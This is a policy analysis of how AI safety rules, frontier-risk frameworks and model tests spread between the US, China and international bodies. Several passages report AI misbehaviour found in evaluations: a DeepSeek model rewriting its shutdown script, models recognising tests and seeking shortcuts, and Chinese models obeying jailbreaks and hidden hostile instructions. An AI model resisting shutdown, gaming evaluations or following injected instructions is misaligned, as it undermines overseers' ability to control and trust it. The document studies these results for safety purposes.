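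**International standards.** WTO members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. A regulation that follows an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. These rules give SC 42's voluntary standards some legal weight. But SC 42 has no test for dangerous capabilities, so governments writing one have no international test to follow. If SC 42 published one, a government that chose a different test might have to defend its choice.

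A government that describes its AI rule as a security measure runs little legal risk under WTO rules. The WTO's main treaties let a member take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a panel ruled for the first time that it could review such a claim, but the United States maintains that only the member itself can judge. When China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing.

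**Mutual recognition.** Under a mutual recognition agreement, each country accepts test results from approved laboratories in the other. A manufacturer can then have a product tested at home against the foreign country's requirements. This saves the cost of a second test without changing either country's requirements or level of safety. The AI Act lets a foreign body assess high-risk systems if its country has such an agreement with the EU. The EU has had one with the United States since 1998, covering goods such as telecommunications equipment, but has none with China.

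Recognition of AI model tests would require the two sides to agree on what the test measures and to trust whoever runs it. A score that depends on the wording of a prompt is hard for a foreign regulator to interpret, and the tester may have to handle secret questions about weapons. Trust between the United States and China is declining even in the testing of ordinary electronics. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission voted to stop accepting tests from laboratories controlled by the Chinese government.

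The agreement on technical barriers also covers only goods. A medical scanner that contains AI is a good, but an online chatbot is more likely a service. The WTO's rules on technical standards for services are much looser. Lawyers have not settled how to classify a downloaded model. Trade law therefore applies more fully to AI in machines and devices than to frontier models.

### What Chinese exports carry

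The Brussels effect is less useful to China, which tries to spread its influence through what it sells and gives away. When a government buys a network, a data centre or a city surveillance system from a company such as Huawei, it also gets Chinese technical specifications, training for its engineers and a reason to buy compatible equipment later. These sales can spread rules about how machines connect, but they do much less to spread rules about how to test a model. China's AI hardware is also in short supply. Practitioners at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai put Huawei's AI chips roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

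Open-weight models have spread further. Alibaba's Qwen family has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (2026) from the USCC, which advises the US Congress on China. Qwen models have been downloaded nearly a billion times, according to a press report cited in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Qwen.

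*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an article that Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, wrote with Xu Lei. Zhang says that countries offered strong open models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

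Downloadable Chinese models do little to spread China's safety rules. The duties that GB/T 45654 places on a company, such as keeping banks of test questions, don't transfer to a developer abroad who downloads a model. The model does retain behaviors learned in training, including refusals and official positions on Chinese politics, but users can remove many of these. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions that the original avoided.

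If a developer keeps detailed weapons material out of an open model's training data, every downloaded copy has the same protection, and putting the knowledge back takes data and expertise. China's framework recommends this but doesn't require it. The effects of a binding Chinese rule on training data could therefore spread with open models, unlike those of a rule on filters or registration. Foreign governments would still not have adopted the rule, and a developer abroad could train the missing material back in without breaking a local law.

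The popularity of China's AI models might make officials abroad more willing to listen to China. Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would gain little support without them. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in the city. Its members all belong to what Chatham House calls the Global South, and include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. Premier Li Qiang had proposed WAICO a year earlier, and President Xi Jinping promised at the launch to help developing countries build their AI capacity. China plans to offer about 5,000 training places through regional bodies in which it has influence.

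Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier, except that WAICO's main benefit is access to models instead of loans. This makes conditions harder to enforce, because a bank can refuse a loan to a country that ignores them, but China can't take back weights that anyone has already downloaded. WAICO could still spread rules if its training courses teach officials to use Chinese standards, since a ministry with no AI staff may well start from the standards it knows. The results would take years to appear in national laws.

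So far WAICO's members seem free to adopt rules from elsewhere. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk much as the EU's Act does, and Brazil later became a founding member of WAICO. Tanner and colleagues record that CAICT, the Chinese state institute, tried more directly to spread testing methods in Geneva in July 2026, when it invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and evaluation resources. Neither the United States nor the EU has joined WAICO, so even successful WAICO rules would apply to the leading American developers only if members made compliance a condition of market access.

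### Chips as leverage

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In principle, the restrictions could help spread safety rules, because Washington could offer chips to companies that accept American tests. This is the closest either rival comes to the leverage the EU has over countries that want to join it. The Biden administration took a small step in that direction in January 2025 with a global licensing system that attached security conditions to some foreign data centres, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to comply.

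China has since shown that it may refuse the chips. The United States cleared Nvidia's H200 for sale, but in January 2026 Chinese customs agents were told to block it, according to the newsletter AI Central. The American conditions required the chips to stay inside China, while the Chinese government told companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their operations abroad. Few companies would therefore have taken a safety test attached to such a sale.

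Smuggling and foreign data centres weaken the leverage further. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) values the restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. The Asia Society found that Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on foreign chips, which they use through partners abroad. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, considers a middle path more likely than either bargaining with China over technology or strictly enforcing the controls.

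The controls have probably delayed some dangerous capabilities in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5 percent of America's computing power and was therefore two years behind. The controls have also given China a reason to release open models, since developers around the world can improve them at no cost to Beijing. Cheung and Wang describe open weights as a hedge against the controls. If they are right, the controls, which were meant to slow Chinese AI, have also helped spread capable models whose safeguards can be removed.

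### Controls on the models themselves

In 2026 both governments began to treat models as goods that they might need to keep at home. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department then authorised release to certain trusted partners. Read literally, the order would also have stopped foreign government institutes from testing the models without permission. Washington imposed the controls because of the models' hacking abilities and had lifted them by 9 July, when the FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) appeared.

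On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and the rules would not apply to technology that is already public. The Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. Public consultation closed on 15 November. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, and within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI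 from going global* (2026).

Chinese scholars had been arguing for graded controls on open models for years before the American order. At a roundtable at China's supreme court in May, a month before the order, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a filing process for basic models, security assessments for frontier models and a near-ban on openly releasing the most sensitive ones. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, describes the controls that Beijing was considering in July as mirroring the American ones. The American order may have hurried Beijing along, but both governments were also reacting to Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed Beijing too.

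Controls like these have a safety purpose as well as a commercial one. China's commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Leaving online access out of the controls is consistent with this aim, because a company can monitor and block users of its own service but can do neither once it hands over a model's weights. The Chinese scholar Huang Li would go further and forbid developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. That would be an enforced pass threshold, which no leading jurisdiction has for open-weight models.

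Tighter export controls would also limit the spread of Chinese rules, since foreign developers would have fewer strong Chinese models to adopt. Chinese laboratories told the Asia Society that they felt no pressure to close their models, even while officials were discussing restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The draft rules would probably let most open releases continue. But to apply the restrictions on malicious software, officials will need a way to measure what a model can do, which could give China its first compulsory test for a frontier AI risk. The test would apply only to technology leaving the country, so a developer could deploy the same model inside China without testing it.

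## Company safety frameworks and shared test methods

An AI developer can adopt a foreign competitor's safety practices without waiting for a government to require them. Leading American and British laboratories publish their safety policies, and researchers in many countries publish test questions and testing software, so a Chinese company can download much of what it needs. Chinese developers and institutes have readily adopted the tests, but they have been slower to adopt the Western policies' central promise to hold back a model that proves too dangerous.

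### Company policies and the Seoul commitments

A company safety framework specifies which safeguards a developer will apply when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. For example, a developer may promise to test each new model on biology and, if the model could help a novice make a weapon, to release it only after adding filters and protecting its weights from theft. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, summarised its safety policies for the Bletchley summit in autumn 2023 and published a full framework in May 2024.

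A few days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which turned this practice into a shared promise. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain what it would do if a model reached them, and publish all this before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen. Four more companies signed later, including MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

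AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept these promises. Compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies worldwide published or updated a safety framework in 2025, but that most such efforts remain voluntary.

Some of the published frameworks are also weak on when and how a company must act. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) thought Meta had set its trigger for action too high. They found that xAI had numerical thresholds but didn't specify how crossing one would lead to new safeguards. A company can therefore meet the Seoul requirement to publish a framework while placing almost no limits on what it releases.

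### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024 an industry alliance run by CAICT, a Chinese state institute, released a pledge on AI *anquan* signed by seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect their data, secure their infrastructure, be open about their models and support research on frontier safety.

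The pledge covers some of the same subjects as the Seoul commitments, but it leaves out their thresholds and the promise not to release a model that crosses one. AI Frontiers describes the pledge as closely mirroring the commitments, and its drafters probably had them in mind, since they were widely publicised and came out seven months earlier. In terms of the four depths of adoption, the companies adopted the vocabulary and a general duty to test, but no pass threshold.

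CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, released an updated version of the pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The first five promises stayed the same. The sixth now included preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk scenarios, but it didn't define either phrase and no longer mentioned agents or robots. A new seventh promise committed the companies to international exchanges on safety. AI Safety in China counted five new signatories, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo and the network equipment maker ZTE, which would bring the total to 22. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round, so it may have signed the original pledge without endorsing the revision.

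CAICT has also published summaries of 43 practices that companies use to carry out the promises. *AI Safety in China* found the summaries too generic to show what any individual company does, which makes them little help in checking compliance. In February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed another set of commitments, this one on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

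### The Shanghai framework

At the same conference in July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that does contain thresholds. It covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that runs without human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

In each area, a developer looks for a yellow line, which is an early warning sign, and a red line, which marks an unacceptable risk. The developer may release a model below the yellow line and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, it must strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model. Above the red line, it must suspend development or deployment.

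The table compares this framework with the two sets of commitments.

| | Seoul commitments (2024) | Chinese commitments (2024 and 2025) | Shanghai framework (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | 17 Chinese companies, later 22 | No signatories; guidance for any developer |
| Safety testing | Required | Required | Required |
| Danger thresholds | Each company sets and publishes its own | None | Yellow and red lines |
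| Response when a model crosses one | Don't develop or deploy it unless safeguards reduce the risk | None | Tighter controls at yellow, suspension at red |

The Shanghai framework was plainly written with knowledge of the Western ones, and AI Safety in China, which Concordia publishes, acknowledges the resemblance. Its list of risks is longer than most. It includes collusion between AI systems, which is rarely a category of its own in the West, but not nuclear or radiological weapons, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic cover. Western frameworks also differ from one another. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and it dropped persuasion. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

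Western companies also disagree about how exact a threshold should be. Among the policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, those of xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while most of the others describe dangerous capabilities in words. A score is easier for outsiders to check, but a developer can train a model to get the score it wants. The Shanghai framework combines the two approaches by using test results as warning signs and defining its red lines by outcomes.

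The frameworks differ most in who has to follow them. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote frameworks for their own releases, so each company at least controls whether its framework is followed. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia wrote theirs as guidance for other developers, and they have no say over what DeepSeek or Alibaba releases.

They applied the framework themselves to 18 Chinese and foreign models. None crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The testers couldn't rule out that most were also in that zone for biological and chemical risks, which would call for controlled deployment under the framework. Some of these models had open weights, so their developers could no longer control who used them.

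The framework may have more influence through national standards than through voluntary adoption. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's new AI working group, and Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair. At the group's first meeting, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks. But its published priorities for 2026, such as agents, guardrails and personal information protection, are closer to ordinary product safety.

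### What changed in 2026

Until recently, Chinese companies published very little about the safety of particular models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result that readers could match to the model, and nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count gives minor variants the same weight as flagship models, which probably lowers the percentage, and companies may have run tests they didn't publish.

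Several of the same companies did more in the second half of 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card (a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) for Hy4 and included outside tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese developer. When Tencent (2026) announced the model on 4 November, it promised the card and the weights "in the coming days". The card was therefore not available at launch, but anyone deciding whether to download the weights could soon consult it.

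Moonshot released **Kimi K3.1 Pro** on 23 October 2026 after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but erased only about a sixth of its gain over the earlier model. The model would still be far more useful to an attacker than anything Moonshot had released before.

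Moonshot's method matters because the company published the model's weights on 4 November, and users find it harder to restore missing knowledge than to remove a filter. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent did something similar with Hy4, limiting the cybersecurity material in training to reduce the risk of misuse. Since 2024, TC260's framework has recommended keeping weapons data out of training, so the two companies may have been following Chinese advice as much as foreign examples. Outsiders cannot tell from either result how much hacking skill would be too much.

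In August 2026 Z.ai announced that its model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would delay publishing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay, Z.ai tested the model with selected security partners and strengthened the controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent ones at the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models best at hacking.

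The two-week delay gives defenders some time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the model, but it doesn't keep the model from attackers afterwards. Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the tests were finished, which suggests that it was working to a schedule rather than a pass mark. A bad enough result might have changed the plan, but the company hadn't publicly said what that result would be.

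Z.ai is the only one of these companies that signed the Seoul commitments. It had already begun to disclose more about its risk assessments in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute listed it alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having done so. A staged release comes closer to what it promised in Seoul, but signatories must also publish their thresholds and commit to stopping if a model crosses them. Most of the visible progress since 2025 has been at Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which never signed.

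### Tests that cross borders

The British AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models. Developers can use it to give a model questions and tools and grade what it does. The Shanghai laboratory used Inspect for its 2025 tests. AI Frontiers cites this as evidence that Chinese testers were moving closer to British and American methods. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley.

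Companies can borrow a test much more easily than a threshold. A test is free, saves months of work and lets a developer compare its model with foreign ones, which it already wants to do for marketing, while a threshold may force it to give up a product. China also produces its own tools. The Shanghai laboratory's OpenCompass runs hundreds of benchmarks on Chinese and foreign models, and the Asia Society considers it stronger on Chinese-language tests than comparable international platforms.

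Three organisations have tested enough Chinese models to allow some comparison.

Concordia AI runs a public platform that tests leading Chinese and Western models for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a higher risk index if it has more dangerous abilities or weaker safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, over the year before the platform's first results, the highest index any model had reached rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. These figures describe the riskiest model available, not the typical one, because a single high-risk release can raise the record and safer releases can't lower it.

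OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas. The indices for DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models rose and then fell in some areas. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. According to the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, Concordia launched a second version of the platform and then reported in August that the indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may reflect new tests, since the platform had changed.

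DeepSeek also paid Concordia to test one model in depth. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas tested, the model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best comparison model. It could help someone find and exploit a security flaw but couldn't on its own carry out a complete attack on a live target. On some biology benchmarks it did better than human experts or other human baselines. When testers tried to get round its safeguards, its safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

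In tests of whether it would allow itself to be shut down, the DeepSeek model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of the relevant cases, or 12 percent with external guardrails. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those guardrails, so the higher figure is the relevant one for them. Concordia urges caution about both figures because the model often showed signs of recognising this particular test. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no veto over the findings, some of which are unflattering.

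CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 and at first focused on harmful content and resistance to attack. In July 2025 it rated 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It judged the risk controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

The full results are more alarming than the ratings. Non-experts who asked the models for attack software got working code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. AI Safety in China reported that the models refused less than 40 percent of the time when faced with advanced attacks on their safeguards. A body under a Chinese ministry measured this frontier risk on models from Chinese companies. The tests measured what non-experts can do with a model's help,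 but had no comparison group working without one.

In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse and agents to the benchmark. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these, and its first results were for agents on phones and other devices. Companies register voluntarily and receive certificates. In July, Chinese authorities began building a separate benchmark to test for more familiar problems, such as data leaks and made-up answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

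In September 2025 CAISI, the American centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick to get round the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions hidden in their work. CAISI was still interested in how far China lags in 2026, and Lawfare cites a joint American and British evaluation that put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind the leading American models.

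CAISI also counted how often each model repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives, and found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers as in those of US models. The Chinese standard GB/T 45654 also tests political content, but by opposing criteria, so an answer about Taiwan that passes in one country could fail in the other. The two countries cannot share a test for such questions, even if it is translated well.

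In tests on weapons and hacking, CAISI, CAICT and Concordia all found that Chinese models had weak safeguards against deliberate attack. Concordia and CAISI also found that American models were better protected. CAISI has a mandate to promote American AI, CAICT belongs to a Chinese ministry, and Concordia accepted DeepSeek funding for one study. Because they had different reasons to slant their results, their agreement on these broad findings is more convincing, but this doesn't extend to the specific numbers.

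### Why one test gives different numbers

CAISI's 94 percent and CAICT's refusal rate of under 40 percent both describe how models respond to attacks, but they cannot establish which group of models was safer because the testers used different models, questions and attacks. Two laboratories can get very different scores even when they test the same model with the same questions.

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have studied this problem together since 2024. The network includes the American, British, Japanese, Korean, Singaporean, Canadian and EU bodies, but no Chinese body. In 2025, Singapore led a joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards, and had both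 an AI model and people grade the answers.

The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the gaps depended on the type of harm. Developers do much of their safety training in English, so a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in Telugu. A literal translation can also change the question, for example when a crime or slang word has no local equivalent. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, so an American and a Chinese tester could give different but accurate descriptions of it.

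**The grader.** In the joint exercise, the AI grader's reliability varied with the language, and members concluded that people still had to check it. Small errors are enough to change a verdict. Suppose that a share *h* of a model's answers is harmful, and that a grader catches a share *s* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. The measured failure rate is:

*h·s* + (1 − *h*)·*f*

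If 10 percent of the answers are harmful, a grader that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones reports a failure rate of 10.8 percent. A second grader that catches 80 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent reports 8.9 percent. Under a 90 percent pass mark like the one in GB/T 45654, the same answers fail with the first grader and pass with the second.

Testers of hacking skills have to decide how many tries a model gets, which software it can use and how long it may work. If a model solves a task 20 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Both figures are correct, but a regulator who saw only the first would judge the danger very differently from one who saw only the second. Network members ran another exercise in 2025, testing agents for leaks of sensitive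 information, fraud and hacking. They were again more interested in how to test than in which model did best.

A tester can examine the bare model or the service that a company sells, which usually has extra filters (guardrails). CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so it measured the model without any filters that DeepSeek adds online. Concordia tested V4 Pro both ways and found that guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk. A comparison between an unfiltered Chinese model and a filtered American service therefore partly measures the filters. The comparison is still fair for open-weight models, since attackers would choose the version without filters.

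Public test questions end up in training data, a problem known as contamination, and models can memorise the answers. If a model would otherwise get 60 percent of a test right but has memorised a quarter of the questions, it scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 70 percent. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is on a test of refusals. The effect also depends on the training data's language and origin, so a benchmark that has circulated for years on American websites may favour some developers over others. Concordia checked for contamination and also searched its logs for cases in which the model had looked up answers or exploited flaws in the test environment. It found few exact shortcuts, but the model showed a worrying tendency to look for them.

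Models that recognise a test are a harder problem, because the tester can follow every agreed step and still record behaviour that the model wouldn't show in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that such recognition became more common in 2025 and made reliable testing before release harder. If one developer's models recognise tests more often than another's, identical procedures will favour the first developer.

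Laboratories can control most of the other differences if they publish their prompts, settings and grading instructions, or run the same test side by side. Chinese officials and experts say they want something like this. An action plan issued at the 2025 Shanghai conference called for shared platforms whose safety tests countries would mutually recognise, and Zhou raised mutual recognition again at TC260 in 2026. China is outside the network, so its testers can read the published methods but don't take part in the side-by-side trials, where participants find out why their results differ. Concordia has some contact of this kind with Europe through the EU's AI Office, which chose it in 2026 as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what to require of outside testers.

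### Safety as compliance

Some observers doubt that any of this reflects a real interest in safety. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the 2026 World AI Conference for the Asia Society, concluded that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. Their regulators care mostly about political content, and the laboratories' plans largely omit loss of control. Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make this worse, because companies short of computing power cut back on testing. They have a motive to say so, since they want the controls lifted, but testing does compete with training and paying customers for the same chips.

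SemiAnalysis's figures fit this view. If developers tested models for their own reasons, more than nine of 857 releases would probably have come with test results at launch. The Chinese commitments fit it too. Companies promised what regulators and customers already expected, and left out the one promise that could have prevented them from releasing a model.

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference and wrote in the same Asia Society report, saw more change. He describes a growing network of testers and institutes that treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. The Shanghai laboratory is the network's technical centre, but it also builds models that compete with those it tests, and Triolo found little public evidence that it has legal power to demand access to a company's model before release. The network is good evidence that some people in China take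 frontier risks seriously, but weaker evidence that the companies do, since they can ignore those people.

The companies' conduct in 2026 is harder to explain as compliance with the law. Zhang Linghan, a prominent Chinese scholar of AI law, has said that Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming of frontier models, according to ChinAI. DeepSeek therefore went beyond its legal duties when it paid for an outside test and let Concordia publish the results. Moonshot accepted a lower score on a benchmark that developers like to advertise.

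The companies may have been complying early with rules they expected, though. Officials were discussing restrictions on advanced models with Zhipu and others before GLM-5.3 came out, and China proposed export controls aimed at malicious software a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that wanted to keep publishing its models' weights had good reason to show that it could limit their hacking skills on its own. Chinese laboratories also had a commercial reason to do this, since they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, where customers are used to seeing system cards.

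A laboratory's motive for testing matters mainly when outside pressure changes. A laboratory that tests to satisfy officials will probably test whatever they ask about, and so far officials have asked much more about political content and hacking than about biology or deception. American companies also respond to outside pressure, including from customers, courts and the EU, but several have publicly stated what test results would make them stop, so employees and journalists can hold them to it.

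## Direct sharing between rival governments

Companies can copy a published test without permission, but governments and laboratories keep some of the most useful safety knowledge secret, including test questions about weapons and the classified American standard for hacking ability. Chinese testers can get such American knowledge openly only if Washington decides to share it, and American testers likewise depend on Beijing. The United States faced this choice for decades with nuclear weapons.

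### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the code from setting off the weapon. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 a Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The Soviet Union later installed its own locks, but the American example may not be the reason, since the Soviet Union kept its officers under tight control anyway.

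In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares this case with later ones. By the 1990s, the newest American locks were encrypted electronics built deep into the warhead, so it was hard to explain a lock without also explaining how the warhead was put together. When China asked for help with locks that decade, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American designs.

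The United States was more willing to help Russia and China guard their nuclear material. This work involves sensors, seals, scales and bookkeeping that shows when plutonium has gone missing. American weapons laboratories worked on it with Russian ones from 1994 until the mid-2000s and upgraded security at many Russian sites. A similar programme with China began in 1994 and led to a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The programme ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

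Ding explains the pattern by the complexity of the technology. The idea of putting a lock on a bomb can be explained in a speech, but a working system for guarding plutonium depends on know-how that engineers have never written down and pass on by working side by side. That takes years of contact and enough trust for each side to let the other's scientists in. Politics probably also explains part of the difference, because Russia in the 1990s was short of money and no longer an open enemy, and the United States paid for much of the work there.

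### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, but many AI safety techniques also improve the product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which developers use to make models behave better but which also makes them more useful. A government that shared an improved version of this method with a rival would give that rival a commercial advantage as well as a safety benefit.

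No AI safeguard is as dependable as a lock. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that even the world's leading AI scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. McNaughton could describe a device that worked, but an American official today could offer only partial measures, several of which users can strip from an open-weight model. Private companies also hold much of the knowledge, so the government would need their help to share it.

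Contact between scientists is easier in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Since 2017, Americans writing about AI safety have also had co-authors from China more often than from any other foreign country, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign author. The trust that Ding considers necessary therefore exists to some extent among academics. It is probably much weaker among the officials and company staff who run the most sensitive tests.

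### What a government can share without arming its rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers that rivals should consider before they cooperate on AI safety.

- **Stronger AI everywhere.** The research could raise the highest level of capability that any developer has reached, including dangerous capability.
- **A gain for the rival.** The rival could use the results, or its access to staff and equipment, to catch up.
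- **Leaks about other technology.** Researchers who estimate how well AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- **Sabotage.** A partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built software or misuse shared computers.

They then apply these tests to four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Example | Main danger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about chips and security, or a partner plants a backdoor | Easier to share |
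| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the rules to favour their own industry | Easier to share |
| Infrastructure | Testing software or a shared computing cluster | A rival uses it to build stronger models | Harder to share |
| Evaluation | A test of a model's hacking skills | Testers reveal sensitive knowledge or ways to get more out of a model | Harder to share |

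Verification here means checking a claim that a developer has already made. An evaluator might study a model to discover what data its developer used. A verifier checks the claim that the developer trained the model on a particular dataset, and so should learn little new. The two sides can also limit what inspectors see. Members of the Open Skies Treaty, for example, flew over each other's territory using certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The precedent is mixed, since the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

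An inspector may still notice a data centre's security measures, and a partner could build a flaw into the verification tools that would let the partner fake compliance. To reduce the risk of sabotage, the paper suggests developing these tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

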